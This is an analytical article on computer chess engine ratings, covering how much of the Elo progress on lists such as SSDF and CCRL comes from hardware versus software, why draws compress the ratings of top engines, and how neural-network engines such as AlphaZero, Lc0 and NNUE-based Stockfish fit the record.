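The two programs that SSDF tested on both kinds of 486 gained 37 and 40 points on the faster one. The faster group mixed 50 and 66 MHz processors, which SSDF said differed in speed by only 5 to 10%, so it was roughly 1.5 to 1.65 times as fast as the 33 MHz group. The rule of 70 points per doubling predicts a gain of 41 to 51 points. The actual gains correspond to 51 to 68 points per doubling, but each rating has a margin of error of tens of points, so they don't contradict the rule. Genius 3.0 gained 71 points in the April 1995 list by moving from a 486 to a 90 MHz Pentium.

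Other rules of thumb ranged from 50 to 100 points per doubling. Gibert used 50. JayRod, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, had seen figures of 60, 72 and 75, and traced a figure of 100 to a 2011 book by the computer chess researcher Monty Newborn. JayRod also pointed out that doubling a program's thinking time should gain less than doubling its speed if the opponent ponders (thinks during the program's turn), because the opponent then gets more time too.

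The measured gain from faster hardware also depends on the choice of opponents. In a 2003 forum thread titled "SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed, not 50 or 80 Elo", Nerici (2003) suggested that the higher figures came from self-play, in which a program plays a faster copy of itself. The faster copy searches everything the slower one does and a little more, so it wins more often than it would against a varied field. SSDF's programs played many different opponents. Nerici guessed that the gain against people would be smaller still, since programs resemble one another more than they resemble people.

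### Smaller gains at greater depth

In the 1970s, Ken Thompson ran matches between versions of his chess program Belle that differed only in how far ahead they searched. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that each additional level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. In 1991, the computer chess authors Levy and Newborn estimated that searching one level deeper required six times the speed. Where a level added 200 points, doubling the speed therefore added about 77.

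Levy and Newborn defended the figure of 200 points by noting that, between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained about that much for each level that faster hardware added. Grace objects that this would leave almost no room for software progress in those years, which is implausible.

A 2013 experiment with the engine Houdini 3 shows the decline more clearly. In each match, one copy could examine twice as many positions per move as the other:

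| Positions per move | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

The gain per doubling fell below 70 points beyond 4 million positions, or at about 1 million for Stockfish 8. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a study of more than 110,000 games, also found that the gain per doubling shrank until the curve was almost flat, although the results for its longest searches came from only a few hundred games each.

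Today's lists test engines well beyond these points. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) calculated that CCRL's Blitz games give an engine time to search about 37 million positions per move on the reference computer. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass put the gain for top engines at almost zero, down from about 70 points in the past.

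One change in software worked against this decline. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Schröder explained that engines once needed three to four times as much work to look one move deeper, but now needed only 1½ to 2 times as much because they ignored more of the possible moves. Doubling the speed therefore added more depth than before. In a test of Komodo 9.3 in *Doubling of time control*, doubling the thinking time from about 25 to 50 seconds a move raised the average depth from 28.0 to 29.9, so each extra level took about 1.44 times as much work, near the lower end of Schröder's range. However, reported depth is a poor guide to strength, since an engine that ignores most moves can search deeply and still overlook something.

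### The jump of 2008

The top rating on SSDF's list rose 303 points in a year, from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 at the end of 2008. The same two entries are 271 points apart on the scale of the July 2020 list. The 2007 leader was Rybka 2.3.1 on a 1.2 GHz Athlon, and the 2008 leader was Deep Rybka 3 on a Q6600 with four 2.4 GHz cores and a 64-bit operating system. SSDF had changed computers after criticism that its old ones were substandard.

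Grace cites a 2008 commentary by SSDF's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, which says that programs gained an average of 120 points when the hardware changed. If Rybka gained the same amount, hardware accounts for 120 of the 303 points (40%) and software for the other 183.

Comparing one program's ratings on the old and new computers gives a larger estimate. ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* gives Deep Fritz 11 a rating of 3085 on the Q6600, 166 points above Fritz 11 on the Athlon. Fritz was 16 points behind Rybka 2.3.1 on the Athlon and 153 points behind Deep Rybka 3 on the Q6600. By this comparison, hardware accounts for 166 points, or 55% of the rise, and Rybka's new version for 137.

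Other lists confirm that much of the jump came from software. Grace found large jumps on CCRL's and CEGT's lists when Rybka 3 arrived, although neither group had changed its hardware. On 20 June, Rybka 2.3.2a led Naum 3.1 by 55 points on four processors (CCRL, 2008). On 8 August, Rybka 3 led Naum 3.1 by about 200 points, but this was in Chess960, where the gaps between engines may be wider (CCRL, 2008). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also attributes the jump, equal to about four years of ordinary progress, partly to hardware and partly to software, but it relies on Grace's analysis.

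Grace also tried to divide the 120 points among the improvements to the computer. She estimated from CCRL's ratings of different Rybka versions that each doubling of the number of processors added 30 to 60 points and the move to 64 bits added about 30. Four cores are two doublings, worth 60 to 120 points. This leaves at most 30 points for the doubled clock speed, which should be worth 60 or 70 by the usual rule.

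CEGT's results from November 2008 suggest larger effects. Schüle rated Shredder at 2877 on one processor, 2947 on two and 3008 on four, a total gain of 131 points. The 32-bit version of Rybka 2.2n2 was rated 61 points below the 64-bit version. Together, these gains come to 192 points before any increase in clock speed, more than either SSDF estimate for the whole change of computer. But CEGT's games allowed 4 minutes for 40 moves, compared with 2 hours in SSDF's. Extra computing power should help more when an engine has less time per move, so CEGT's gains can't simply be applied to SSDF's games.

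### The new computer of 2017

When SSDF moved to an eight-core Ryzen 1800X in 2017, the top rating on its list rose by only 40 points, from 3366 for Komodo 9.1 at the end of 2016 to 3406 for Komodo 11.01 a year later. On the scale of the July 2020 list, the rise was 59 points.

SSDF (2020) tested several programs on both computers. On the Ryzen, Arasan 21.2 gained 28 points, Deep Hiarcs 14 gained 34 and Wasp 3.5 gained 53. The average gain was 38 points, with a margin of error of about 26 points either way. Part of the gain may not come from speed, because the new computers also had endgame tables for positions with up to six pieces, stored on fast drives (*The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*, 2020).

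Clock speed multiplied by the number of cores gives a rough measure of each hardware upgrade. The Q6600 had eight times the Athlon's total, or three doublings, so SSDF's average gain of 120 points comes to about 40 per doubling, and Fritz's gain of 166 to about 55. The Ryzen had three times the Q6600's total, so the average gain of 38 points comes to about 24 per doubling. This measure ignores that newer processors do more work per clock cycle, and it assumes that programs use every core fully. The decline from 40 to 24 is not certain, because it rests on only three programs with wide margins of error, but it is consistent with the experiments on search depth.

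The top rating rose more after the hardware change than during it. By the end of 2019, Stockfish 10 was rated 128 points above Komodo 11.01 on the same Ryzen processor.

### The share over the whole list

SSDF used the same computer for its leaders for years at a time, so its list also shows how far ratings rose on unchanged hardware. These figures use the ratings of July 2020:

| Years | What changed | Rise of the leader |
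|---|---|---|
| 2002–2007 | programs, on the Athlon | 159 |
| 2007–2008 | programs and computer | 271 |
| 2008–2016 | programs, on the Q6600 | 144 |
| 2016–2017 | programs and computer | 59 |
| 2017–2019 | programs, on the Ryzen | 128 |

The total rise from 2002 to 2019 was 761 points, of which 431 came in periods when the computer stayed the same. The two changes of computer contributed about 158 to 204 points, or 21 to 27% of the rise, if the leading programs gained as much from them as the programs tested on both machines. The share is low partly because SSDF bought so few new computers. Hardware would have accounted for more of the progress seen by someone who replaced their PC every two years.

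The earlier period is harder to divide because the leader's hardware changed often. From 1984 to 2002, the top rating rose by 1,127 points, while the leader's clock speed went from 4 MHz to 1,200 MHz on an Athlon, a little over eight doublings. At 70 points per doubling, faster clocks account for about 576 points, or about half the rise. The Athlon also did far more in each clock cycle than the 1984 chip, which would raise hardware's share, but 70 points per doubling may be too high for the later years. Over both periods combined, hardware accounts for roughly 40% of SSDF's rise of 1,888 points between 1984 and 2019.

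Grace came to a similar conclusion for chess in general. She estimated that programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades. She called the evidence very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain. To check that software had improved too, she compared Rybka versions on equivalent hardware. CCRL rated Rybka 4.1 at 3102 and the 2006 version, Rybka 1.1, at 2892.

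*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) attributes much more of the progress to computing power. It covers ratings and computing speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people until 2006 and the world computer championship after that. Across 31 programs, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

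Hardware and software improved over the same years, so that 88% is not hardware's share of the progress. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, which adds 35 points, and better programming adds another 35 over the same two years. Comparing ratings with computing power would then give 70 points per doubling and an almost perfect fit, although hardware caused only half the gain. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power does cause the improvement, citing experiments and the large sums designers have paid for it. But they also say their estimate for computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to exploit it.

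Their measure of computing power in chess, positions examined per second, also depends on the software. Osterlund made his chess engine about twice as fast on the same computer by rewriting it from Java into C++ (*Elo versus speed*). Their measure counts this speedup as more computing power.

For Go, Thompson and colleagues worked out ratings from opponents' ranks and handicap stones. They found a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as in chess, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation in 104 results. Grace instead used experiments on the individual Go programs Pachi, MoGo and FatMan, in which each doubling of computation added about 100 points, with smaller gains at higher levels. She concluded that hardware could explain about half of the progress in Go as well.

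### Why the share depends on the order

Even exact ratings need not give hardware a single share. Suppose that a list's leader was Wasp 3.5 on a Q6600 and that Arasan 21.2 on a Ryzen replaced it. SSDF's July 2020 list has ratings for all four combinations:

| | Q6600 | Ryzen | Gain from the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasp 3.5 | 3170 | 3223 | 53 |
| Arasan 21.2 | 3251 | 3279 | 28 |
| Gain from the program | 81 | 56 | 109 in total |

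If the computer changes first, the new hardware adds 53 points to Wasp's rating and the switch from Wasp to Arasan adds another 56, so hardware accounts for 49% of the rise. If the program changes first, the switch adds 81 points and the new computer adds only 28, so hardware accounts for 26%. Both calculations use the same four ratings and reach the same total of 109 points. Averaging the two orders gives hardware 37%, but that is a convention and not evidence of which order is right.

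The orders give different results because Wasp gained 25 points more from the Ryzen than Arasan did. With these margins of error, that difference could easily be due to chance. Real differences are likely when the programs are decades apart, since programmers design an engine for the computers of its time.

The measured gain from software can depend on the hardware used for the comparison. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two experiments that would show this. In one, a new engine plays an old one on the old engine's hardware, and the tester reduces the new engine's computing power until the two are equal. In the other, both start on the new hardware, and the tester increases the old engine's computing power until it catches up. In his hypothetical example, the new engine needs 1% of the old computer's power, but the old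 engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power. The software improvement is then equivalent to a 100-fold increase in computing power by the first test and a 10,000-fold increase by the second.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how strong a modern engine would be at the speeds of old computers. He had Stockfish 8 play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older engines, limiting the number of positions it could examine, and used old benchmarks to convert these limits into processor speeds. Stockfish's rating fell from about 3400 on a modern computer to 2850, which he took as Kasparov's level, at about the speed of a 100 MHz 486 from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 480 special chess chips. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) gives Stockfish a rating of about 3000 on a computer equivalent to a 300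 MHz Pentium II from 1997.

In Hippke's test, Stockfish 8 lost 550 points when its speed fell by a factor of about 1,500, an average of 52 points per halving of speed. Thompson and colleagues found a higher figure, 73 points per doubling, possibly because they compared programs of different ages and so included some software progress. Hippke didn't reduce the memory to what a 486 would have had, and his comparison with Kasparov treats engine and human ratings as one scale.

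Hippke estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The modern engine's advantage was smaller at the speed of 386 PCs, the generation before the 486. Software would therefore account for less of the rise if it were measured on computers of the 1980s rather than those of the 1990s.

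## Why do the strongest chess engines now have nearly equal ratings?

On CCRL's Blitz list of May 2026, only 57 points separate first place from sixteenth. Under the Elo formula, a lead of that size predicts a score of only 58%. In Schüle's March update of CEGT's list for slower games, 24 points separate fourth place from eighteenth. Yet Stockfish, which leads the Blitz list, has won 12 consecutive seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running online tournament.

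Part of the explanation is rating compression, in which rating gaps shrink although one program is still reliably better. It comes mainly from draws.

### How draws limit a lead

Suppose two engines draw 90 of 100 games, and the better one wins nine of the other ten and loses one. It scores 54%, which corresponds to a lead of 28 Elo points under the Elo formula. Without the draws, its 9-to-1 record would imply a lead of 382 Elo points.

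Even an engine that never loses can't escape this limit. If D is the share of games drawn, its score is 1 − D/2, so:

largest possible lead = 400 × log10((2 − D)/D)

| Draws | Lead with 90% of decisive games won | Lead with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 382 | no limit |
| 50% | 147 | 191 |
| 75% | 70 | 89 |
| 90% | 28 | 35 |
| 98% | 6 | 7 |

The limit applies only while the draw rate stays the same. An engine that starts winning some of the games that are now drawn can raise the limit.

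A small rating lead can still leave little doubt about which engine is better. In 1,000 games with 98% draws, a score of 18 wins to 2 losses gives a rating lead of about 6 points. Two equal engines would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, only about once in 2,500 such matches.

### How often engines draw

Draws become more common as engines get stronger. On CCRL's Blitz list, engines rated around 2500 drew 18 to 29% of their games, those around 2900 drew 28 to 35%, and those around 3450 drew 53 to 64%. The top ten drew 75 to 90%. Draws made up 45.9% of all games on the list, compared with the 38% that Kaufman reported for CCRL's fast games in 2023.

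The best engines hardly ever lose. Stockfish 17.1's score and draw rate imply that it won about 765 of its 3,086 games and lost about a dozen. Reckless 0.9.0 lost about four of 1,590. Because the top engines lose so rarely, their places on the list depend almost entirely on how often they beat weaker engines.

Extra computing power also narrows the gaps. Karaman's *Stockfish 15 is ready* quotes two of the Stockfish project's own tests, both with the same opening book. Stockfish 15 gained 37 points on one processor core with 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds a move. On eight cores with half the time, which gave each engine about four times as much processor time, it gained 26 points, more than a quarter less.

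TCEC's superfinals, matches between each season's two best engines, show how draw rates have changed. These results come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, which lists only the superfinals that Stockfish won. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Season | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses | Draws | Stockfish's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
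| 6 (2014) | Komodo | 13, 45, 6 | 70% | 38 |
| 9 (2016) | Houdini | 17, 75, 8 | 75% | 31 |
| 14 (2018–19) | Lc0 | 10, 81, 9 | 81% | 3 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Lc0 | 14, 78, 8 | 78% | 21 |
| 25 (2023) | Lc0 | 27, 50, 23 | 50% | 14 |
| 28 (2025) | Lc0 | 36, 43, 21 | 43% | 53 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41, 36, 23 | 36% | 63 |

The share of draws peaked at 81% and then fell to 36%, although the engines kept improving. The main reason is probably the choice of openings. According to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025), Jeroen Noomen and two helpers took the 50 openings for that match partly from the games of famous grandmasters and partly from a collection designed to give White an advantage.

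TCEC's lower divisions also show that openings can affect the draw rate more than strength and thinking time do. *Season 28 premier division statistics* (2025) gives a draw rate of 59.4% for the top division, where games averaged just over two hours. *Season 28 league 1 statistics* (2025) gives 64.0% for the division below, where games took half as long. The next two divisions down had draw rates of 60.6% (*Season 28 league 2 statistics* (2025)) and 55% (*Season 28 entrance league statistics* (2025)). If strength and time alone determined the draw rate, the top division would have had the most draws. The organisers chose the openings in all these events and left the engines little or no choice of variation.

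### Stockfish 13, 14 and 15 on the Swedish list

SSDF's long games and carefully chosen opening books tend to produce many draws between strong engines. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) has the following ratings for four versions of Stockfish on the same Ryzen processor:

| Version | Rating | Margins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 | 3554 | +28 −27 | 658 |
| Stockfish 13 | 3574 | +35 −32 | 480 |
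| Stockfish 14 | 3557 | +39 −37 | 360 |
| Stockfish 15 | 3574 | +42 −39 | 320 |

The commentary lists 480 games for Stockfish 15 instead of 320, but the wide error margins are consistent with the smaller number. From version 9 to version 13, each release added 19 to 36 points, but the next two together added none.

Tests by Stockfish's developers showed clear progress over the same period. They played each opening twice with colours reversed and counted the two games as a pair, which an engine wins by scoring more than one point. They reported that version 14 won four times as many pairs as it lost against the previous release. Version 15, according to its release announcement, was 36 rating points ahead of version 14 and won nine times as many pairs as it lost.

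SSDF's results don't contradict these claims, because SSDF played too few games to test them. Its printed margins match a calculation that assumes no draws, so they are probably too wide. But even if versions 14 and 15 had lost no games, which would give the narrowest margins possible at their scores, the margin on the difference between their ratings would be about 27 points either way. The measured difference of 17 points is so uncertain that it is compatible with a true difference of either 0 or 36 points.

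The developers' tests also relied on self-play, which can show larger rating gains than games against a varied field. In *Stockfish 15.1 is ready*, Blass (2022) was still waiting for a version clearly more than 20 points stronger than Stockfish 13 against other engines on CCRL's slower list. A newer development version looked promising, but he wanted more games. BayesElo's old draw parameter also compressed CCRL's ratings at that time.

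A more recent result is harder to attribute to chance. In February 2026, *scct unofficial 5* (2026), a small tournament mostly between Stockfish versions, rated Stockfish 18 at 3803 and Stockfish 17 at 3800, with 73% draws. The developers had announced a gain of up to 46 points. Each engine had played 1,176 games, so the 3-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, and a gain of 46 under these conditions is very unlikely. The organiser thought there had been little progress since Stockfish 17, "at least via strong openings".

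### Openings that favour White

Testers usually reduce the number of draws by starting games from positions in which White already has a clear advantage. From a balanced position, a slightly better engine may gain an advantage that is still too small to win. If White starts close to winning, a little extra skill can be enough to win with White or draw with Black.

The same two engines can therefore seem much further apart. For each test of Stockfish 15.1 against Stockfish 15, the project played 60,000 games. Blass quotes these results:

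| Starting positions | Gain of Stockfish 15.1 |
|---|---|
| Standard opening book | 7 |
| Unbalanced openings | 17 |
| Chess960, both sides shuffled alike | 29 |
| Double Chess960, each side shuffled separately | 54 |

With this many games, luck accounts for at most a point or two. The bigger gains in shuffled chess partly reflect real specialisation, since Stockfish's developers had added Chess960 positions to the training data. That doesn't explain the difference between the first two rows, because both tests used ordinary chess.

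Openings like these are fair only if they are played in pairs, with each engine taking White once. If White wins both games, each engine scores one point and the pair is level. Pollock (2026) pointed out in *TCEC S29 division P started* that early in the 2026 superfinal, Stockfish had won all seven of its games with White. Reckless had won two of the return games and drawn the other five. Stockfish therefore had seven wins and two losses counted by game, but five wins and no losses counted by pair.

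Pairs also make the margin of error more accurate. If two equal engines play openings from which White wins half the games and draws the rest, each engine wins a quarter of its games, draws half and loses a quarter. Treating these results as independent overstates the variance of an engine's score by a factor of two, because much of the variation comes from which colour the engine plays, and each engine plays both colours once in a pair. Testers avoid this error by calculating the variance from the five possible results of a pair (0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points), a method they call the pentanomial model.

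Normalized Elo adjusts for the fact that draws reduce luck as well as the size of the lead. It divides an engine's excess over 50% by σ, the standard deviation of a single game's result:

normalized Elo = 347 × (score − 0.5)/σ

When games are played in pairs, testers calculate σ from the pair results. The constant 347 makes normalized and ordinary Elo agree for a nearly even match without draws.

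In an example based on BayesElo's model, two engines 50 points apart on its internal scale draw 90% of their games from balanced openings. The example's unbalanced openings give White a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent.

| | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | 90% | 50% |
| Stronger engine's score | 51.4% | 53.6% |
| Lead by the Elo formula | 10 | 25 |
| Normalized Elo | 30 | 50 |
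| Games until the expected lead equals its 95% margin | about 510 | about 180 |

With the unbalanced openings, almost every game ends in a win for White or a draw. These two results take the place of a win and a loss, so the test becomes about as sensitive as one using a game without draws.

The number of games required falls with the square of normalized Elo. Laskos calculated in *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess* that unbalanced openings with about 50% draws raised normalized Elo by a factor of 2.6 over current practice, cutting the games required about sevenfold. He found that giving the weaker engine more time, another proposed remedy, helped much less.

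Stockfish's developers need this sensitivity because they improve the engine in very small steps. For version 15, they tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept about 200, so the 36-point gain averages no more than about a fifth of a point per change. Volunteers lent the project enough computer time to play roughly a billion games in a year.

### What the announced gains mean

The developers announce both a rating gain and a ratio of pairs won to pairs lost:

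| Release | Gain in Elo points | Pairs won for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14.1 over 14 | about 17 | 3 |
| Stockfish 15 over 14 | 36 | 9 |
| Stockfish 16 over 15 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 over 16 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 17.1 over 17 | up to 20 | nearly 2 |
| Stockfish 18 over 17 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 over 18 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

The pair ratio leaves out level pairs, so it has the same weakness as a rating that ignores draws. Version 18 gained 46 points and version 15 only 36, even though version 18 won four pairs for each one it lost and version 15 won nine.

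The missing number can be estimated if the two figures for a release come from the same test and engines win pairs by 1½ to ½. On those assumptions, only about 20% of the pairs were decisive in the test of version 14.1, which used balanced openings. For version 19 the share is about half, which suggests openings with a larger advantage for White. If so, the later gains are measured on a more stretched scale than the earlier ones, and adding up the whole column would not reliably measure progress. The words "up to" also call for caution, because they suggest the most favourable of several tests.

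Some Stockfish developers want a measure that depends less on the choice of openings. In *Add normalized game pair Elo to stats*, vondele (2024) proposed a version of normalized Elo based on game pairs for the project's test site and described it as "largely book independent".

Independent tests can confirm part of the recent progress. Schröder tested a development version of Stockfish from 11 January 2026 in 27,000 fast games against nine engines. It won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, scoring 64%. That score corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points over its average opponent. Counting only the decisive games would give a lead of 327. On his list, it was 26 points ahead of Stockfish 17.1, and each rating had an error margin of only 3 or 4 points.

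Schröder doesn't name the openings in his post, but they probably favoured White, which won 83% of the decisive games, compared with 59% on CCRL's Blitz list. This evidence isn't conclusive, because top engines seldom win with Black even from balanced openings. The draw rate also depended on the opponent. Stockfish drew 69% of its games with Reckless, its closest rival in the run, and 53% with Berserk, the weakest of the nine.

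### Do unbalanced openings measure the same skill?

In 2023, Stefan Pohl decided to replace the balanced openings of his SPCC list. With those openings, the engine Berserk had drawn 11,426 of 15,000 games, more than 76%, and the rest of the top ten drew about as often (Pohl 2023, *SPCC*). Pohl had made several sets of Unbalanced Human Openings (UHO), each giving White a different advantage, and the right set lowered the draw rate to around 50%. In his new list, 16 engines each play 15,000 games (Pohl, *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*).

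Other forum members objected. Karaman thought the old results were already close to reality, since they put Stockfish 51 points ahead of Dragon and Dragon 50 points ahead of Berserk. He compared the change to making one football team play with ten men because matches have too few goals. Another member compared it to timing a 100-metre sprint only between the 30- and 40-metre marks. An engine that starts with an advantage never has to create one, so the test leaves out part of the game.

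Frank Quisinsky, another tester, argued that the strongest engines benefit unfairly because they are more likely to save a draw from a bad position. But defending a bad position is also a chess skill, and every engine has the same chance to do it. Quisinsky guessed that the resulting differences between engines were about 95% right.

Pohl replied by asking, "What is reality in Elo?" He argued that if every list has a high draw rate, their agreement doesn't make the small gaps correct. That is a fair point, but the wider gaps on his new list are no more real than the old ones, and they would wrongly predict the results of games from ordinary openings.

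In *Drawkiller Openings Project*, Van den Bergh, a developer of Stockfish's testing system, saw nothing inherently wrong with unbalanced openings, provided that testers play them in pairs and use the pentanomial variance. That answers the statistical objection but not the one about skill. Laskos came closer to settling the question of skill by treating "Balanced Chess" and "Unbalanced Chess" as two different games, the second of which needs far fewer test games for the same certainty.

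The two games seem to produce much the same order. Three engines appear in the same version and on one processor in both CCRL's Blitz list and Schröder's results:

| Engine | CCRL Blitz | Schröder |
|---|---|---|
| Viridithas 19.0.1 | 3742 | 3684 |
| Clover 9.1 | 3734 | 3658 |
| Quanticade 3.0 | 3728 | 3640 |

The three engines are in the same order on both lists, but the gap between first and last is 14 points on one and 44 on the other. Schröder's games were also faster and his ratings were calculated differently, so the openings may explain only part of the wider gap. With only three engines, we also can't rule out that one of them is especially good at one kind of chess.

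### Is chess close to a ceiling?

One explanation for the nearly equal ratings is that chess may limit how far a stronger engine can outscore other top engines. If perfect play from a normal opening leads to a draw, as the results suggest but nobody has proved, a stronger engine can gain points only when its opponent makes a losing mistake. Reckless's record of about four losses in 1,590 games fits this explanation, as does the smaller gain from Stockfish 15 when both sides had more computing power.

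The near-equal ratings reflect a limit on scores from normal openings, not on the quality of play. Recent versions of Stockfish still clearly beat older ones when the starting positions are difficult enough. The limit also depends on the opponents. Stockfish 17.1 won a quarter of its games on the Blitz list against engines rated on average only 76 points lower, so even very strong engines still make losing mistakes.

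The test results for Stockfish 15.1 are better evidence that ordinary openings no longer separate strong engines well. Its lead over the previous version more than doubled when only the openings changed. An older CCRL list for double Chess960, which Banks reprinted in September 2026, shows a similar effect between different engines. PlentyChess 6.0.2 is 129 points behind Stockfish 17.1 on that list, but only 17 behind on the Blitz list. Some of that difference may come from how well each engine's training covers shuffled positions.

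The engines may also have become more alike. When version 14.1 came out, Stockfish's developers noted that several rivals had adopted NNUE, its way of evaluating positions with a small neural network. For versions 18 and 19, they trained Stockfish's network on positions evaluated by Lc0, its main competitor for years. Engines that learned from the same source could misjudge the same positions and fail to punish each other's mistakes, which would produce more draws.

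The Blitz list allows a rough check of whether engines draw because they are similar, since a few of its engines run large neural networks on graphics cards and search differently from the rest. Two of these, Lc0 0.29.0 and Stoofvlees II, drew 80% and 75% of their games, while eight conventional engines rated within five points of them drew 82 to 87%. Similarity may account for some draws, but engines that differ also draw often. In the 2018–19 superfinal, Lc0 depended on a neural network and Stockfish did not yet have one, and they still drew 81 of 100 games.

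Finally, some rivals really have caught up. After TCEC's Season 28, Chessdom wrote that three engines used to dominate the top division but at least six could now compete for a place in the next superfinal. On Schröder's list, a January 2026 version of Reckless was rated 44 points above Reckless 0.8 and level with Stockfish 17.1. Two months later, an updated Reckless lost the superfinal 59–41 to an updated Stockfish.

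## Did neural networks break the chess record?

Neural networks reached the top of computer chess in three events. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a private match, but it never entered a public list. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source project to reproduce AlphaZero, entered the lists but ran on a graphics card. Stockfish 12 added a neural network, NNUE, in September 2020 and ran on the same processors as earlier versions. None of these events caused a sudden jump in the leading ratings, but they made it harder to define equal hardware.

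### How the engines evaluate and search

Stockfish 8, AlphaZero's opponent, evaluated a position by adding up human-defined features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a tuned weight. This was quick enough to do for millions of positions a second. Its alpha-beta search assumed that each side would pick its best move, and it skipped any line that couldn't affect the choice because a better alternative was already known.

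*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a very different program, AlphaZero. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the result. The program uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search to choose a move. It repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, preferring moves with a high probability, good results so far and few earlier visits. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes this evaluation in the average for each move along the line. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

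Averaging works well with a neural network because the network can badly misjudge individual positions, and these errors tend to cancel out in an average. In alpha-beta search, by contrast, the largest error can determine the move.

A large network needs far more arithmetic per position, so in DeepMind's second match AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Graphics cards and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) can do much of this arithmetic in parallel, which makes them much faster at it than an ordinary processor, but Stockfish can't use them. Lc0 has the same kind of network and search as AlphaZero, so a tester can't run both Lc0 and Stockfish at their best on the same type of processor.

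NNUE avoids this problem because it replaces only the evaluation and keeps the alpha-beta search. The network is small, and its inputs describe where the pieces stand. A move changes only a few of those inputs, so the engine updates only the affected part of its calculation. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish examined about half as many positions a second with NNUE as without it. Testers could still run both versions on the same processor for the same amount of time.

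### AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish

| | First match (published 2017) | Second match (published 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours + 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for analysed positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead by the Elo formula | 100 ± 33 | 52 ± 8 |

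Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought the first result meant little. In a statement reprinted in Pineta's *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, he objected that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, although its developers had worked hard on when it should think longer. chess24 lists two other complaints, the small memory and the unusual number of cores. In the forum thread *Reactions about AlphaZero from top GMs*, Laskos called it silly to complain about the time control after a score of 28–0. Another member quoted Romstad's summary that the match compared "apples to orangutans" and answered that he had just pointed out some facts.

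In its second match, DeepMind addressed most of the objections. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gave Stockfish the same number of cores as in the TCEC championship and let it manage its own time. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, adds that Stockfish had endgame tables. AlphaZero won further matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book.

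AlphaZero's lead was only about half as large in the second match. The conditions of the first match may have hurt Stockfish, but longer games also tend to produce more draws, and these two results don't show how much each factor mattered. With 84% draws, even an unbeaten program would have led by only 56 Elo points. The matches with unequal thinking time are more informative. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish won only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero.

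Independent testers could not repeat any of this, because DeepMind did not release the program. It published only 210 of the 1,000 games, according to ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*. DeepMind calculated Elo ratings for AlphaZero during training from games among its successive versions and Stockfish, so Stockfish was the only link to the public lists.

A public rating would also have depended heavily on the hardware. AlwaysHasIt's volunteer spreadsheet, *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, puts AlphaZero at 3970 on CCRL's scale under DeepMind's conditions, but at 3480 on a GTX 980 Ti, a gaming graphics card. These estimates are rough, but the 490-point gap is about nine times AlphaZero's lead in the second match.

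### Lc0 on the public lists

CCRL at first tested Lc0 on ordinary processors without a graphics card, and in May 2018 it gave an early version a rating of 2651. On those processors, the program mostly examined only 12 to 16 positions a second. When readers of *CCRL 40/40 Rating List* (2018) asked for a test on a fast graphics card, one forum member replied that CCRL's principle was equal hardware, which testers checked with a processor benchmark. Another compared the request to entering a motorcycle in the Tour de France. The reply was that CCRL had already admitted Lc0 to the list but was running it without the hardware that made it fast.

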